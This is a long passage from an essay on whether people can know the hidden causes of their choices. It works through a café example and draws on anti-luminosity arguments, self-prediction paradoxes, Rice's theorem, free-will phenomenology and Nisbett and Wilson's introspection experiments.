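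Another reply, from Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008), is that Williamson's argument works only if a person's feelings and her beliefs about them can fail to match even when she reflects ideally. They may always match in that case, if part of what it is to feel cold is that a reflective person would believe she felt cold. Her belief would then end when the feeling did, so even at the last cold moment she would not be close to being wrong, and Step 3 would be false.

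Other papers limit or reject Williamson's argument. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, points out that even if no significant mental states are luminous, mental events and processes may be. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that an argument that may work against the luminosity of knowledge doesn't straightforwardly apply to belief. *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument altogether, but offers a separate refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold, and a counterexample to the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

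Berker's reply is plausible for feelings, but it doesn't help Ruth, because her friend's influence does not consist, even partly, in her believing that she was influenced. If it did, there could be no hidden causes. Jenkins's suggestion doesn't help her much either, since she could always know that she was deliberating without knowing what was swaying her.

Williamson's reasoning also applies directly to the claim that nothing else influenced Ruth. On one possible afternoon, her friend's order has no effect. On another, it raises the chance that Ruth will order tea by one in a million. Ruth can't tell the two afternoons apart. If she believes on the first that nothing else influenced her, she would believe the same on the second and be wrong. By Williamson's standard, she doesn't know it on the first afternoon either, at least if the tiny influence could easily have been there.

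Williamson's argument is an obstacle to certifying that *no* hidden cause was at work, but not to the weaker claim that nothing influenced Ruth *much*. Many afternoons separate no influence from a strong one, so she may have plenty of margin when she makes the weaker claim. The argument doesn't show whether, or how often, people overlook strong influences.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

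The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of deterministic laws, no predicting machine can predict everything, including its own future states. This matters for Ruth because predicting her own choices seems like a way to test whether she knows everything that moves her. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, thought Popper's argument was a reasonable objection to the idea that a perfect calculator could foresee everything.

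As Fink explains in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, the intuition behind Popper's argument is a regress. When a machine makes a prediction about itself, the prediction changes the machine. The machine then has to predict the effects of that change, and this new prediction changes it again, and so on.

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, thought the problem was more fundamental. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a super-scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and writes a description of it. If the description is about the man's breathing, reading it may excite him and change how he breathes. But the scientist can allow for that and write something that will be true once the man has read it.

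In an invented example, a man who reads a forecast of *r* breaths a minute then takes 9 + *r*/4. If the scientist forecasts 16, the man takes 13. If the scientist corrects the forecast to 13, the man takes 12.25. The regress is harmless here because repeated corrections bring the forecast closer and closer to 12, and a forecast of 12 comes true (9 + 12/4 = 12).

MacKay thinks no such correction is possible when the description covers the part of the brain that takes it in. If the man believed the description, that part of his brain would change and the description would be out of date. It may be valid for the scientist who keeps it private, but for the man it is "something which you would be wrong to believe". MacKay concludes that the man's choice is "logically indeterminate" for him, and that he would be right to believe that he has a decision to make, which won't be made unless he makes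 it.

A listener asked MacKay about a man so contrary that he chooses prunes if a scientist tells him he will choose porridge. The listener suggested that the scientist could tell him "porridge" and privately predict prunes. MacKay agreed, but replied that the private prediction would fail if the scientist told it to the man.

Even a simple machine without a brain can make any forecast it receives false. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a forecast of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a box would be easy to build, and its input and wiring determine each flash, yet no forecast it receives can be true. More information about the box or a faster computer doesn't help. An onlooker who learns which forecast is about to be entered,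 and keeps quiet, can predict the flash every time.

Most agents are not like this box. Suppose Ruth can order only tea or coffee, and her friend first shows her a forecast of her order. Her order might depend on the forecast in four ways. A forecast is stable if it comes true when she sees it.

| Kind of agent | Order after seeing "tea" | Order after seeing "coffee" | Stable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
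| Settled on tea | Tea | Tea | "Tea" |
| Settled on coffee | Coffee | Coffee | "Coffee" |
| Compliant | Tea | Coffee | Both |
| Contrary | Coffee | Tea | None |

Only the contrary agent has no stable forecast. If Ruth's worry about her sleep is strong enough, she can read that she will order tea, believe it, and order tea. Fink argues against Popper and MacKay that a forecast may remain true after the agent hears it because it already includes the effect of hearing it. He admits that this is only his intuition about how such problems work out, and nobody has shown that a complete description of a brain has a stable version. But MacKay's claim that there is never a stable version seems too strong for choices, because many different brain states can lead to the same choice. Ruth may still order tea even though reading the forecast certainly changes her brain.

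Accurate self-prediction can be a poor test of self-knowledge. The compliant agent's predictions always come true because it makes them. Ismael gives a purer example, in which a machine is asked what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is correct. Similarly, if Ruth announces that she will have tea and then has it, she may only have kept her word.

Fink thinks the stable cases also change how we should describe the chooser. If a forecast can be true for everyone, then a person who hasn't yet decided doesn't know a truth about her choice, whereas MacKay held that there was no such truth for her to know. Fink considers her ignorance compatible with determinism and essential to deliberation, because Ruth can weigh tea against coffee only while she doesn't know which she will order.

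Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this counts against determinism. Takács claims that the paradox shows "scientific determinism" to be self-contradictory. Syrakos's *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no bearing on the nature of determinism or on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Part of the dispute is about words, since Popper used "scientific determinism" for the thesis that someone inside the world could in principle predict any event in it. The box is a good objection to that thesis but not to determinism about choice, because the forecast and the wiring determine every flash. A choice can therefore be unpredictable to the person who makes it and still be fully caused, so Ruth can't cite her inability to foresee her own order as a sign that nothing determined it.

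### The words "and nothing else"

The contrary box seems to create a puzzle for determinism. If the past fixes the future, a predictor that knew enough about the past should be able to work out what the box will do, even when it has to tell the box its prediction. Part of Ismael's solution is that no predictor inside the universe could know enough.

In Newton's physics, no collection of past events, however large, determines a later event by itself, because the past could always have contained something more, such as another body whose pull changes the outcome. The collection fixes what happens next only together with the fact that it is everything there was. An observer inside the universe could gather facts forever without ever learning that there are no more. This limit is easier to see in Einstein's special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences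 on an event tomorrow are too far away for anyone here to have learned of them today.

Ruth's claim has the same form. She can correctly list her worry about sleep, the time of day and her early meeting as causes. To establish that there was no hidden cause, she has to add "and nothing else", which she can't infer from anything on the list. This problem isn't unique to introspection, since a scientist with a complete scan of Ruth's brain would also need to know that nothing outside the scan had made a difference. The scientist might have much better evidence for that than Ruth does, but it would have to come from something other than the list of causes already found.

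Physicists usually deal with unknown outside influences by isolating what they study, so that those influences are too weak to matter. They accept that some influence may remain. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves more general impossibility results for physical devices that observe or predict, and compares them to the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop.

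### Reading one's own program

All of these agents learn about themselves by observing themselves or making forecasts. An agent might do better by reading the instructions it runs on. If Ruth were a program, she might print her code and look for any line that made her order depend on her friend's.

Any program can be given a function that returns the program's complete source code, according to teaching slides from Vassar College (2026), and a corresponding theorem holds for Turing machines, the idealised computers that logicians study. Programs can therefore contain full descriptions of themselves, contrary to the old worry that nothing can, but it is difficult to work out what their code will do.

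Suppose someone claims to have written a checker that can examine any program and always predict correctly whether it will order tea at half past four. We can then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, orders coffee if the checker predicts tea, and orders tea otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program, so the claim is false. The program works like the contrary box, except that it produces the forecast itself.

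The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, published in 1953. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem* (2022) states it for any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which inputs a program accepts. No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Placing an order that sometimes depends on a friend's order is a property of this kind, so no general method would let every program find out, by examining its own code, whether its friend's order ever affects its own.

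The theorem covers only what a program finally computes, so some facts about how it works can still be decided. For example, the Alignment Forum's *Rice's Theorem* notes that one can easily find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. The theorem also doesn't exclude a method that always finds a property when it is there but may run forever when it isn't. For a program that always finishes, we could try one pair of inputs after another, changing only the friend's order within each pair. If her order ever matters, we will eventually find a case. If it never does and there are infinitely many inputs, the search will never end. Like Ruth, we could discover a hidden influence but could not establish by searching that there is none.

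The search ends if a program has finitely many possible inputs. A café program might take in only the hour, what the friend orders (tea, coffee or nothing) and which of two drinks comes first on the board. That makes 144 cases (24 × 3 × 2). We can run them all, compare those that differ only in the friend's order, and rule out her influence if the program's order never changes between them. This method soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A hundred more yes-or-no inputs would multiply the number of cases by about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion cases a second would need thousands of trillions of years.

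If the code never reads the friend's order, directly or through anything that depends on it, then her order can't affect the result, and we can prove this without running the program. This is the nearest thing to the a priori knowledge that Malebranche thought we lacked about the soul. An agent with code like this could know that a particular influence on it was impossible.

Rice's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and brains, whose memories are finite. In principle, one could trace a finite system through all its possible states. But a checker that simulates another system bit by bit needs at least as much memory as that system, plus some for its own work. An agent that already uses all its memory therefore can't simulate itself this way, and would have to rely on shortcuts or on a larger machine.

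Even a successful proof depends on the fourth condition. Suppose someone has tampered with the function that returns the agent's code, so that it leaves out the one line that reads the friend's order. The agent could analyse the copy it receives correctly and still conclude that its friend has no influence on it. To find the missing line, it would have to compare its copy with an unaltered one.

Anyone with a copy of the code could do the same analysis, so reading one's own code is not introspection. If Ruth had a printout of whatever runs in her head, her friend could search it for hidden causes as well as she could. The friend would probably be the more reliable judge, because whatever influenced Ruth's choice would be less likely to influence her friend's reading.

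## Whether choosing feels uncaused, and whether the feeling is evidence, 1951 to the present

Ruth has no printout of what runs in her head, but some defenders of free will think she doesn't need one, because choosing feels undetermined. If they are right, she doesn't have to search for causes and assume she would have noticed any, because the absence of a determining cause would be part of her experience. Critics dispute both whether choosing feels like this and whether the feeling would be evidence that nothing determined the choice.

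### Seeing no head and seeing that there is no head

In 1951 the Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell invited his readers to make "the introspective experiment". He reported that he could not help believing that "it lies with me here and now, quite absolutely" which of two open possibilities he adopts. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) quote him in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, along with other philosophers who report much the same experience. John Searle, for example, says we sense that we could be doing something else right now, with all other conditions the same.

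Adolf Grünbaum examined the same feeling in 1952 and found, as Mill had, only a sense that he could have acted otherwise if a different motive had prevailed.

A stage trick suggests how Campbell and Searle might have gone wrong. A woman sits in front of a black backdrop with a black cloth over her head. Because the audience can't see her head, she looks as if she doesn't have one. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong used this trick in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) to defend the view that mental processes are physical processes in the brain against the objection that they don't appear to be. He answered that people mistake not being aware that their thoughts are brain processes for being aware that they are not. He argued that we should expect this illusion even if materialism is true.

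The same mistake could produce a feeling of freedom. Ruth is not aware of anything that determines her to order tea, and it could easily come to seem to her that she is aware that nothing does. In their survey *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma and Inarimori (2025) report that the philosopher Terry Horgan warns against confusing the two. They also describe a narrower mistake that Richard Holton identified. A person may experience her choice as not settled by her beliefs, desires and intentions, and take this for an experience of nothing settling it, although the state of her brain might.

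The comparison with the trick leaves open when the slide occurs. The audience really do seem to see a headless woman. If Ruth is like them, choosing feels undetermined to her, but only because of what she fails to notice. She might instead make the slide later, when she describes her choice to her friend. In that case she never had the feeling, and her description is wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could experience a choice as undetermined. Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, quotes Holton, who says he has no idea how an experience could have the absence of a determining cause as its content. He also quotes Tim Bayne, who thinks we can no more experience the falsity of determinism than the date the Taj Mahal was completed.

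That would be a good objection if Ruth's experience had to be about determinism, a theory about the whole past and the laws of nature. O'Connor (2019), in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, claims more carefully that we experience a power to settle what our motives leave unsettled, and that we could have such a power only if nothing determined our choices. Similarly, someone can see a box as empty without thinking about spiders, even though a box with a spider in it isn't empty. O'Connor finds this plausible but admits that it is controversial and hard to resolve.

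Horgan accepts part of this description. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, he considers what it is like to raise a hand and close it into a fist. He says we experience ourselves as moving our fingers, rather than observing a wish move them as we might observe one billiard ball moving another. But he argues that this experience can be accurate even if physical causes produce everything we do. If so, Ruth can experience herself as the source of her order without experiencing it as undetermined.

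### What people say when researchers ask

Philosophers may be poor witnesses, because their theories can influence what they find or how they describe it. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wanted to hear from people with no theory to defend. They found little earlier research, but they discuss a 1927 study in which the psychologist Honoria Wells and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids. In each of hundreds of trials, the observers chose one of two liquids to drink and immediately described what choosing had been like.

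They mostly described it passively. One said that a liquid with the made-up name Ziv "seemed to draw me". Later, after being told to attend closely to something they felt they were missing, they began to mention the self and a "consciousness of action", using terms they knew from the psychological literature. Practice may have helped them notice something that was already there, but it may also have taught them to find what the theory led them to expect.

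Nahmias and colleagues then ran a pilot survey of 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. They asked the students to imagine or recall a tough decision after which they thought, "I could have chosen otherwise," and to say what they meant by it. Sixty-two percent said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Thirty-five percent said they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 percent chose neither answer.

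They also asked twelve people to think aloud while choosing between three apartments. The participants mostly just mentioned features they liked or disliked, which resembles Ruth's account of her choice. Their remarks don't show whether they felt that anything determined their choices.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, criticise the survey of undergraduates. It told students to think that they could have chosen otherwise, without finding out whether they had felt this when they chose. It asked about past decisions rather than present ones, and about tough decisions, where "could" can mean something else. According to legend, Martin Luther said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, but he may have been expressing his commitment while still feeling that the choice was up to him. Nobody checked whether the students understood what it would mean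 for everything to be exactly the same.

Deery and colleagues tried to fix these problems in three online studies, which followed the same steps:

1. Participants considered a simple choice and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it felt as if they could take either option. (One group instead rated whether they could have chosen differently in an imagined past choice.)
2. Those who agreed read about determinism under the unfamiliar name "causal completeness". They learned that if it is true and we replayed the past up to Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate, Obama would choose Biden again.
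3. They answered true-or-false questions about it. Anyone who answered wrongly got an explanation and a second chance, and anyone who failed again went no further.
4. The rest rated how far they agreed that, if causal completeness is true, their earlier experience or statement was mistaken, or they couldn't really have chosen differently.

Participants in a comparison group considered their uncertainty about which of two buttons would win a small bonus. They rated whether causal completeness would mean that they had known the answer all along.

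| What participants considered | People who reached the last step | Mean agreement that determinism conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering a sled, imagined as long ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving to one of two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| Giving to one of two tree charities, with real money | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving real money to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
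| Choosing one of two buttons | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button wins | 38 | 2.66 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people thought that determinism conflicted with being able to take either option but not with being uncertain. In the first step, five groups rated whether they felt, at that moment, able to take either option, and 195 of the 214 people agreed that they did.

It is less clear that the feeling itself conflicts with determinism. Only the first sled group rated whether something was mistaken about how the decision *felt*, and their mean was the lowest of the six for being able to choose. In the charity and button studies, people rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently". They could have agreed only because they had just read that, under causal completeness, decisions have to happen as they do. Deery and colleagues reply that the sled study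 avoids this worry and supports the same conclusion, which is true, though the support is weaker.

Honma and Inarimori also object that people had to recall their experience after reading about determinism, which may have changed how they thought of it, and that they could have passed the test by luck. With two tries at each of two questions, someone who guessed every time would pass more than half the time. In a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, about 95 percent of people who had passed a simple comprehension test still agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires do nothing in a deterministic world. Anyone who believes this will naturally think that determinism conflicts with how choosing feels.

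The study also used the wrong kind of uncertainty for its comparison. Some compatibilists say that our options feel open when we deliberate because we don't yet know which we will *choose*, but the comparison was with not knowing which button would *win*.

### How far introspection can settle it

Better surveys might answer these objections, but Honma and Inarimori describe four problems that affect the whole enterprise. One is that the experience of choosing may vary between people and from one choice to the next. Capes, who often feels that he could act otherwise, says he doesn't clearly feel it when he pulls his toddler out of the way of a bus. Letting the child run into the road doesn't seem to him to have been an option. If experiences differ this much, Campbell and Grünbaum may both have described their own experience correctly and been wrong only about other people's.

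Another problem is that beliefs can shape experiences, an effect psychologists call cognitive penetration. If a libertarian's choices feel undetermined because she believes they are, she argues in a circle when she cites the feeling as evidence for the belief.

People may also be unable to describe the experience in enough detail. Almost anyone can tell coffee from apple juice, but it takes a professional taster to describe a coffee's flavour precisely. Whether an experience of freedom leaves room for determinism may be a detail that most people can't report reliably.

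The last problem is relevance. If people also act freely without deliberating, a study of deliberation covers only some of their free actions. Campbell thought free will operates only when duty conflicts with a person's strongest desire. By that standard, neither Ruth's order nor a choice between two tree charities tests it. Others think we also exercise free will in easy, everyday choices. Brain recordings made before people move don't settle what deciding is like either, because the participants reported *when* they became aware of wanting to move.

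Horgan and Timmons (2011), in *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will*, ask whether introspection can show that our experience of free will would be accurate only if libertarians were right. They consider several aids to introspection, including thinking aloud, arguments that combine introspection with other evidence, and the psychologist Russ Hurlburt's method, in which people note what they were experiencing just before a randomly timed beep.

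A beeper might prompt Ruth to report her experience while the choice still feels up to her, which would be better than asking her later. But she could report that feeling perfectly and still not know whether it is compatible with determinism. To find out, she would have to work out what "up to me" requires, and introspection alone may not tell her.

The studies therefore give good evidence that most people feel able to take either of two options, and weaker evidence that this feeling excludes determinism.

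### Trusting an appearance until something defeats it

Deery and colleagues report results that support the view that choosing feels undetermined, but say they are not inclined to treat this feeling as evidence that our choices really are undetermined. Campbell did treat it as evidence, arguing that we should accept the impression unless we have good reason to doubt it. O'Connor argued similarly in 1995, and warned that if we distrusted such experiences without a special reason, similar doubts would undermine much of what we think we know about the world.

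Keith Lehrer defended this position in 1960 against an example from Carl Hempel, which Capes recounts. A timid man in a hypnotist's audience gets up to make a speech. He truthfully says that he feels completely free, although instructions he received under hypnosis may have determined his choice. Lehrer agreed that such a feeling can be misleading but argued that it can still be adequate evidence, just as we rely on our eyes even though they can mislead us. He concluded that we can know by introspection that we have free will.

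Capes defends the weaker claim that feeling free gives us some reason to believe that we are free. If the timid man learns about the hypnosis, he has a reason to stop treating his feeling as support for his belief, which philosophers call an undercutting defeater. Most of us have no such reason. Capes adds that the mere possibility of determinism doesn't give us one, and that he knows of no compelling evidence that determinism is true of human action.

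Lehrer is right that fallible evidence is still evidence. But Derk Pereboom, whom Capes also quotes, thinks not only that the feeling could be mistaken, but that it would be the same if something determined our choices and we were ignorant of enough of the causes. If so, we can't tell from the feeling whether our choices are determined, just as Spinoza's stone couldn't tell from its striving whether something had pushed it.

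A defender can say the same about sight, since a brain in a vat, fed signals by a computer, could have all our visual experiences. But if Ruth wonders whether an apple is made of wax, she can bite it, and over the years she has learned how well she can tell real apples from wax ones by looking. She has never known on other grounds that a choice of hers was undetermined, so she can't find out how reliable the feeling is as a sign of such choices.

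The defender may answer, as Reid would, that even biting the apple relies on senses we have to trust without checking. That seems right, and Ruth may therefore be reasonable in believing she is free. But the answer doesn't show how often she would notice a cause that moved her.

### The Martian device

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen, who himself believes in libertarian freedom, imagines that Martians put a tiny device in every human brain at birth. Whenever a person has to decide something, the device causes her to decide as its program requires. Capes assumes that she can't detect it and still feels free. Van Inwagen's argument is short:

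1. If we could find out by introspection that we have free will, we could find out by introspection that we have no Martian device.
2. We cannot find that out by introspection.
3. Therefore we cannot find out by introspection that we have free will.

Jean-Baptiste Guillon replied in 2014 that the argument is like sceptical arguments about perception. Ruth can't tell by looking that she isn't a brain in a vat, yet few people conclude that she can't see her cup. According to Capes, Guillon holds that any reply that works against the sceptic about the cup will also work against van Inwagen. Guillon also accuses van Inwagen of inconsistency, because van Inwagen defends free will by reflecting on morality, which doesn't seem any better than introspection at detecting Martian devices.

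Capes considers a version of the argument aimed at his own weaker claim, and first shows that it proves too much. He imagines a device that moves its wearer's body directly, so that the wearer performs no actions at all. Capes can't tell by introspection that he isn't wearing one, so by the same reasoning, his experience of typing a sentence would give him no support for believing that he is typing it.

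He then rejects the principle that evidence for a claim is always evidence for whatever follows from it. If an animal in a zoo looks like a zebra, that is evidence that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule with painted stripes. But its looks are not evidence that it isn't a painted mule, because a painted mule would look the same. Likewise, Capes says, feeling free is evidence that one has free will but not that one has no Martian device.

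This is a reasonable defence of the feeling as evidence of *freedom*, but it doesn't give Ruth what she needs, which is a way to rule out hidden causes. A cause that influences her without changing her experience is like the paint on the mule. Zoo visitors can dismiss the possibility of a painted mule because they know something about zoos. Ruth would need similar background knowledge about herself to dismiss a hidden cause, and on Capes's reasoning the feeling of freedom doesn't supply it.

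### Caruso's critique and the direct reply

Caruso argues in *Consciousness and Free Will* that people who appeal to the feeling infer their freedom at least partly from finding nothing that determines their decisions. They therefore rely on the completeness assumption, which he traces to Descartes.

Caruso answers the argument from introspection with evidence that people act on mental states they are not aware of, and give sincere but false explanations of what they did. For example, a hypnotist tells someone to crawl on the floor after waking. The person does so and, when asked why, says something like "I think I lost an earring down here". Caruso concludes that if unconscious states control much of what we do, the argument "loses all its force".

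His argument works against anyone who infers freedom from an unsuccessful search for causes. Campbell and O'Connor could say that they don't infer it but believe what directly appears to them. O'Connor considers a similar account by Shaun Nichols and finds it psychologically implausible that each of us forms the belief this way. He also points out that libertarians don't usually deny that unconscious causes influence us, only that such causes together determine *all* our choices. The crawling man's action had a hidden cause, but that doesn't show that every choice has a determining one.

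The headless woman illusion makes this reply less secure. The woman simply looks headless to spectators, without their reasoning that they would have seen a head if there had been one. The appearance still depends on their failure to see the head, and once they learn about the black cloth, they have good reason not to trust it. If a similar failure makes choosing feel undetermined, evidence that we often miss causes would weaken the feeling as evidence, even for people who never made Caruso's inference. Nobody has shown that the feeling arises this way, so the evidence of missed causes is a reason to be wary of the feeling but doesn't refute it.

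### Why an undetermined choice would not be enough

Capes thinks that even an accurate feeling of being undetermined would fall short of what libertarians want. He divides libertarianism into two claims:

- Some people sometimes have free will.
- Free will requires that nothing determines certain choices or actions, or their immediate causes.

Suppose Ruth's order feels undetermined and really is. She learns something about her order, but not what free will requires. Many compatibilists hold that people can be free whether or not determinism is true, so they can accept that her choice was undetermined and still reject the second claim. For her experience to support that claim, Ruth would have to experience the absence of determination as *necessary* for freedom. Capes thinks it is obvious that no experience could have that content, so we need philosophical argument to establish the claim.

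An undetermined choice might not be free. If a random event in Ruth's brain had tipped her towards tea, her order would have been undetermined, but the randomness would not obviously have given her more control over it.

Capes does think the feeling supports the first claim, and he compares having it to seeing an apple. An apple must have a certain genetic structure, which nobody can see, but seeing what looks like an apple still gives us reason to believe that one is there. In the same way, he says, feeling free can support the belief that we are free even if freedom requires an absence of determination that we can't feel. This seems right as long as choices that feel free usually are free. That is much harder to check than whether things that look like apples are apples, which we have often done.

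### Believing in freedom without relying on the feeling

O'Connor now doubts that belief in freedom rests on experience. He says that an account based on experience makes four empirical assumptions:

- People in all cultures have the experience of freedom.
- The belief comes from the experience, and not the other way round.
- The experience is reliably connected to the process of choosing.
- We believe that other people are free because we infer that they are like us.

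He doesn't think the evidence has seriously undermined any of these, but he finds them less evident than the corresponding assumptions about the senses.

He suggests that belief in freedom is more like our belief that the physical world follows regular causal patterns. We assume such patterns before we begin to investigate, without first collecting evidence for them. Similarly, he thinks people are naturally disposed to see themselves and others as agents with some freedom of choice, and that this belief is justified a priori. Experience may help trigger the belief as children develop, but its justification doesn't depend on that experience.

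Reid's natural conviction had much the same role. O'Connor emphasises that the belief could prove false. He can imagine neuroscience advancing enough to provide significant evidence that deliberation is close to deterministic. Libertarians, he says, are betting that it won't. If it does, he thinks people should revise their ideas of freedom and responsibility, because they could not bring themselves to give up moral practice altogether.

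The comparison with causal patterns is helpful but imperfect. When we rely on those patterns, we make predictions that could fail but usually succeed. It is harder to say what would go wrong if we wrongly believed in libertarian freedom, since people whose choices were determined could deliberate, make promises and blame each other just as we do. So O'Connor may have shown that we can reasonably start from the belief, but this gives us less reason to think it true than we have for causal patterns.

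O'Connor's a priori justification also differs from the a priori knowledge Ruth would need to know her own causes. He defends a general belief that people often act freely, which we may hold before we have evidence for it and may have to give up later. A priori self-transparency would require proof, and it would have to cover everything that contributed to a particular choice.

O'Connor acknowledges that even if people often act freely, his account doesn't establish that a particular action was free. He thinks we settle that in practice by looking at the circumstances, especially whether the person felt uncertain between alternatives. That may be a sensible way to decide whether Ruth's order was free, but it doesn't reveal everything that influenced her order, and O'Connor accepts that we know our own motives imperfectly. So Ruth may be entitled to believe that she often chooses freely and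 still have no idea that her friend's order affected hers.

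## Experiments on unnoticed causes of human choices, 1977 to the present

An experimenter could test whether other people's orders affect what customers like Ruth order. Suppose an assistant stands at the head of the café queue and tosses a coin for each customer behind her, ordering tea on heads and coffee on tails. Of 100 customers who hear her order tea, 70 order tea themselves. Of 100 who hear her order coffee, 50 order tea. The coin should have made the two groups alike in everything else, so about 20 of the 70 tea drinkers would probably not have ordered tea if she had ordered coffee.

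The researcher then asks the 70 why they chose tea. If they all say the person ahead didn't influence them, about 50 of them are right. The other 20 are wrong, but the researcher can't tell which. If 10 people mention the person ahead, the detection rate is at most 10 out of 20, and it is lower if some of those 10 would have ordered tea anyway.

The order at the head of the queue is the planted cause. These numbers are invented, but psychologists have used this design since the 1970s, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

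### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pairs on the right much more often.

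*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the percentages from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account. The numbers of people below are calculated from those percentages.

| Position | Share of choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 12% | 6 |
| Second from left | 17% | 9 |
| Third from left | 31% | 16 |
| Rightmost | 40% | 21 |

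When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look, as if they thought they had misheard the question or the interviewer was insane. Nisbett and Wilson say that people think of knit, sheerness and weave as reasons for liking stockings, but not of their place on a table.

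They found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices by changing how the garments smelled. They saw a similar preference for items on the right when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

Perhaps only a minority of the people in the stocking experiment were wrong to deny that position affected their choice. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair, and so about 26 would have chosen one of the two on the right. In fact 37 did, so position may have changed as few as 11 choices. The other 41 people might have picked the same pair wherever it lay, perhaps because of how the light fell on it, and been right to deny that position mattered. But since nearly everyone denied it, most of the people whom position did affect must have been wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some people may have suspected an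 effect and denied it to avoid looking foolish.

### Reasons that anyone could have given

Nisbett and Wilson suggest how people could easily explain why they chose a pair of stockings even if they couldn't observe the cause. They think people answer much as an outsider would, by asking what usually causes that sort of choice. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be relying on the general belief that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. He might check his memory only to make sure that his worst enemies weren't there.

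On this account, people can be right about their reasons as long as the real cause is the kind they would expect, but they will do no better than observers who know only the situation. When Nisbett and Wilson described some of their experiments to people who hadn't taken part, those people predicted much the same influences as the participants had reported, and made the same mistakes.

Ruth's friend could have given the same explanation for Ruth's order. This doesn't show that Ruth also inferred it, because she could have noticed her worry about sleep while her friend guessed it. But the fact that her explanation sounds sensible isn't evidence that she reached it by introspection.

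Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies is closer to the café example, because they planted the cause. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide", in this case) from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked to explain their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

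About half the students who gave an expected answer would probably have given it without the word pairs, so a student who credited his mother may have been right. When Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. They then compared the number of students who reported an influence with their estimate of the number actually influenced. Nobody reported an influence for one target word, but for another there were 244 reports for every 100 students estimated to have been influenced, so most of those reports must have been mistaken.

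Participants also reported being influenced by things that had made little or no difference. In one study, 90 students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, yet 55 percent of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another study, students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The average emotional impact was almost the same either way, but 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

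The earlier calculation assumed that there were no false alarms. If *f* is the probability that a person reports a cause when there was none, then the probability that a cause was at work, given that she reports nothing, becomes

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose someone thinks a cause is as likely to be present as absent, and would notice it eight times in ten if one is present. If she never has a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of a cause from 0.50 to about 0.17. If she has false alarms as often as the students who heard the saw, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 0.31.

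People can mistake the direction of an influence. In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Since his looks and accent were the same in both, his manner must have affected how students judged them. But students denied that their overall liking for him had influenced those ratings, and those who disliked him said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

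Ruth could make the same mistake. If she likes her friend and follows her lead, tea may start to appeal to her more. She could then truthfully report that preference without noticing that it came from her friend's influence.

### Whether position worked through something people could report

Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that researchers have greatly exaggerated how much people's decisions depend on things they aren't aware of. They think Nisbett and Wilson asked the wrong question about the stockings, an objection they credit to Smith and Miller. People usually examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up choosing the last one on the right, because the pairs were identical.

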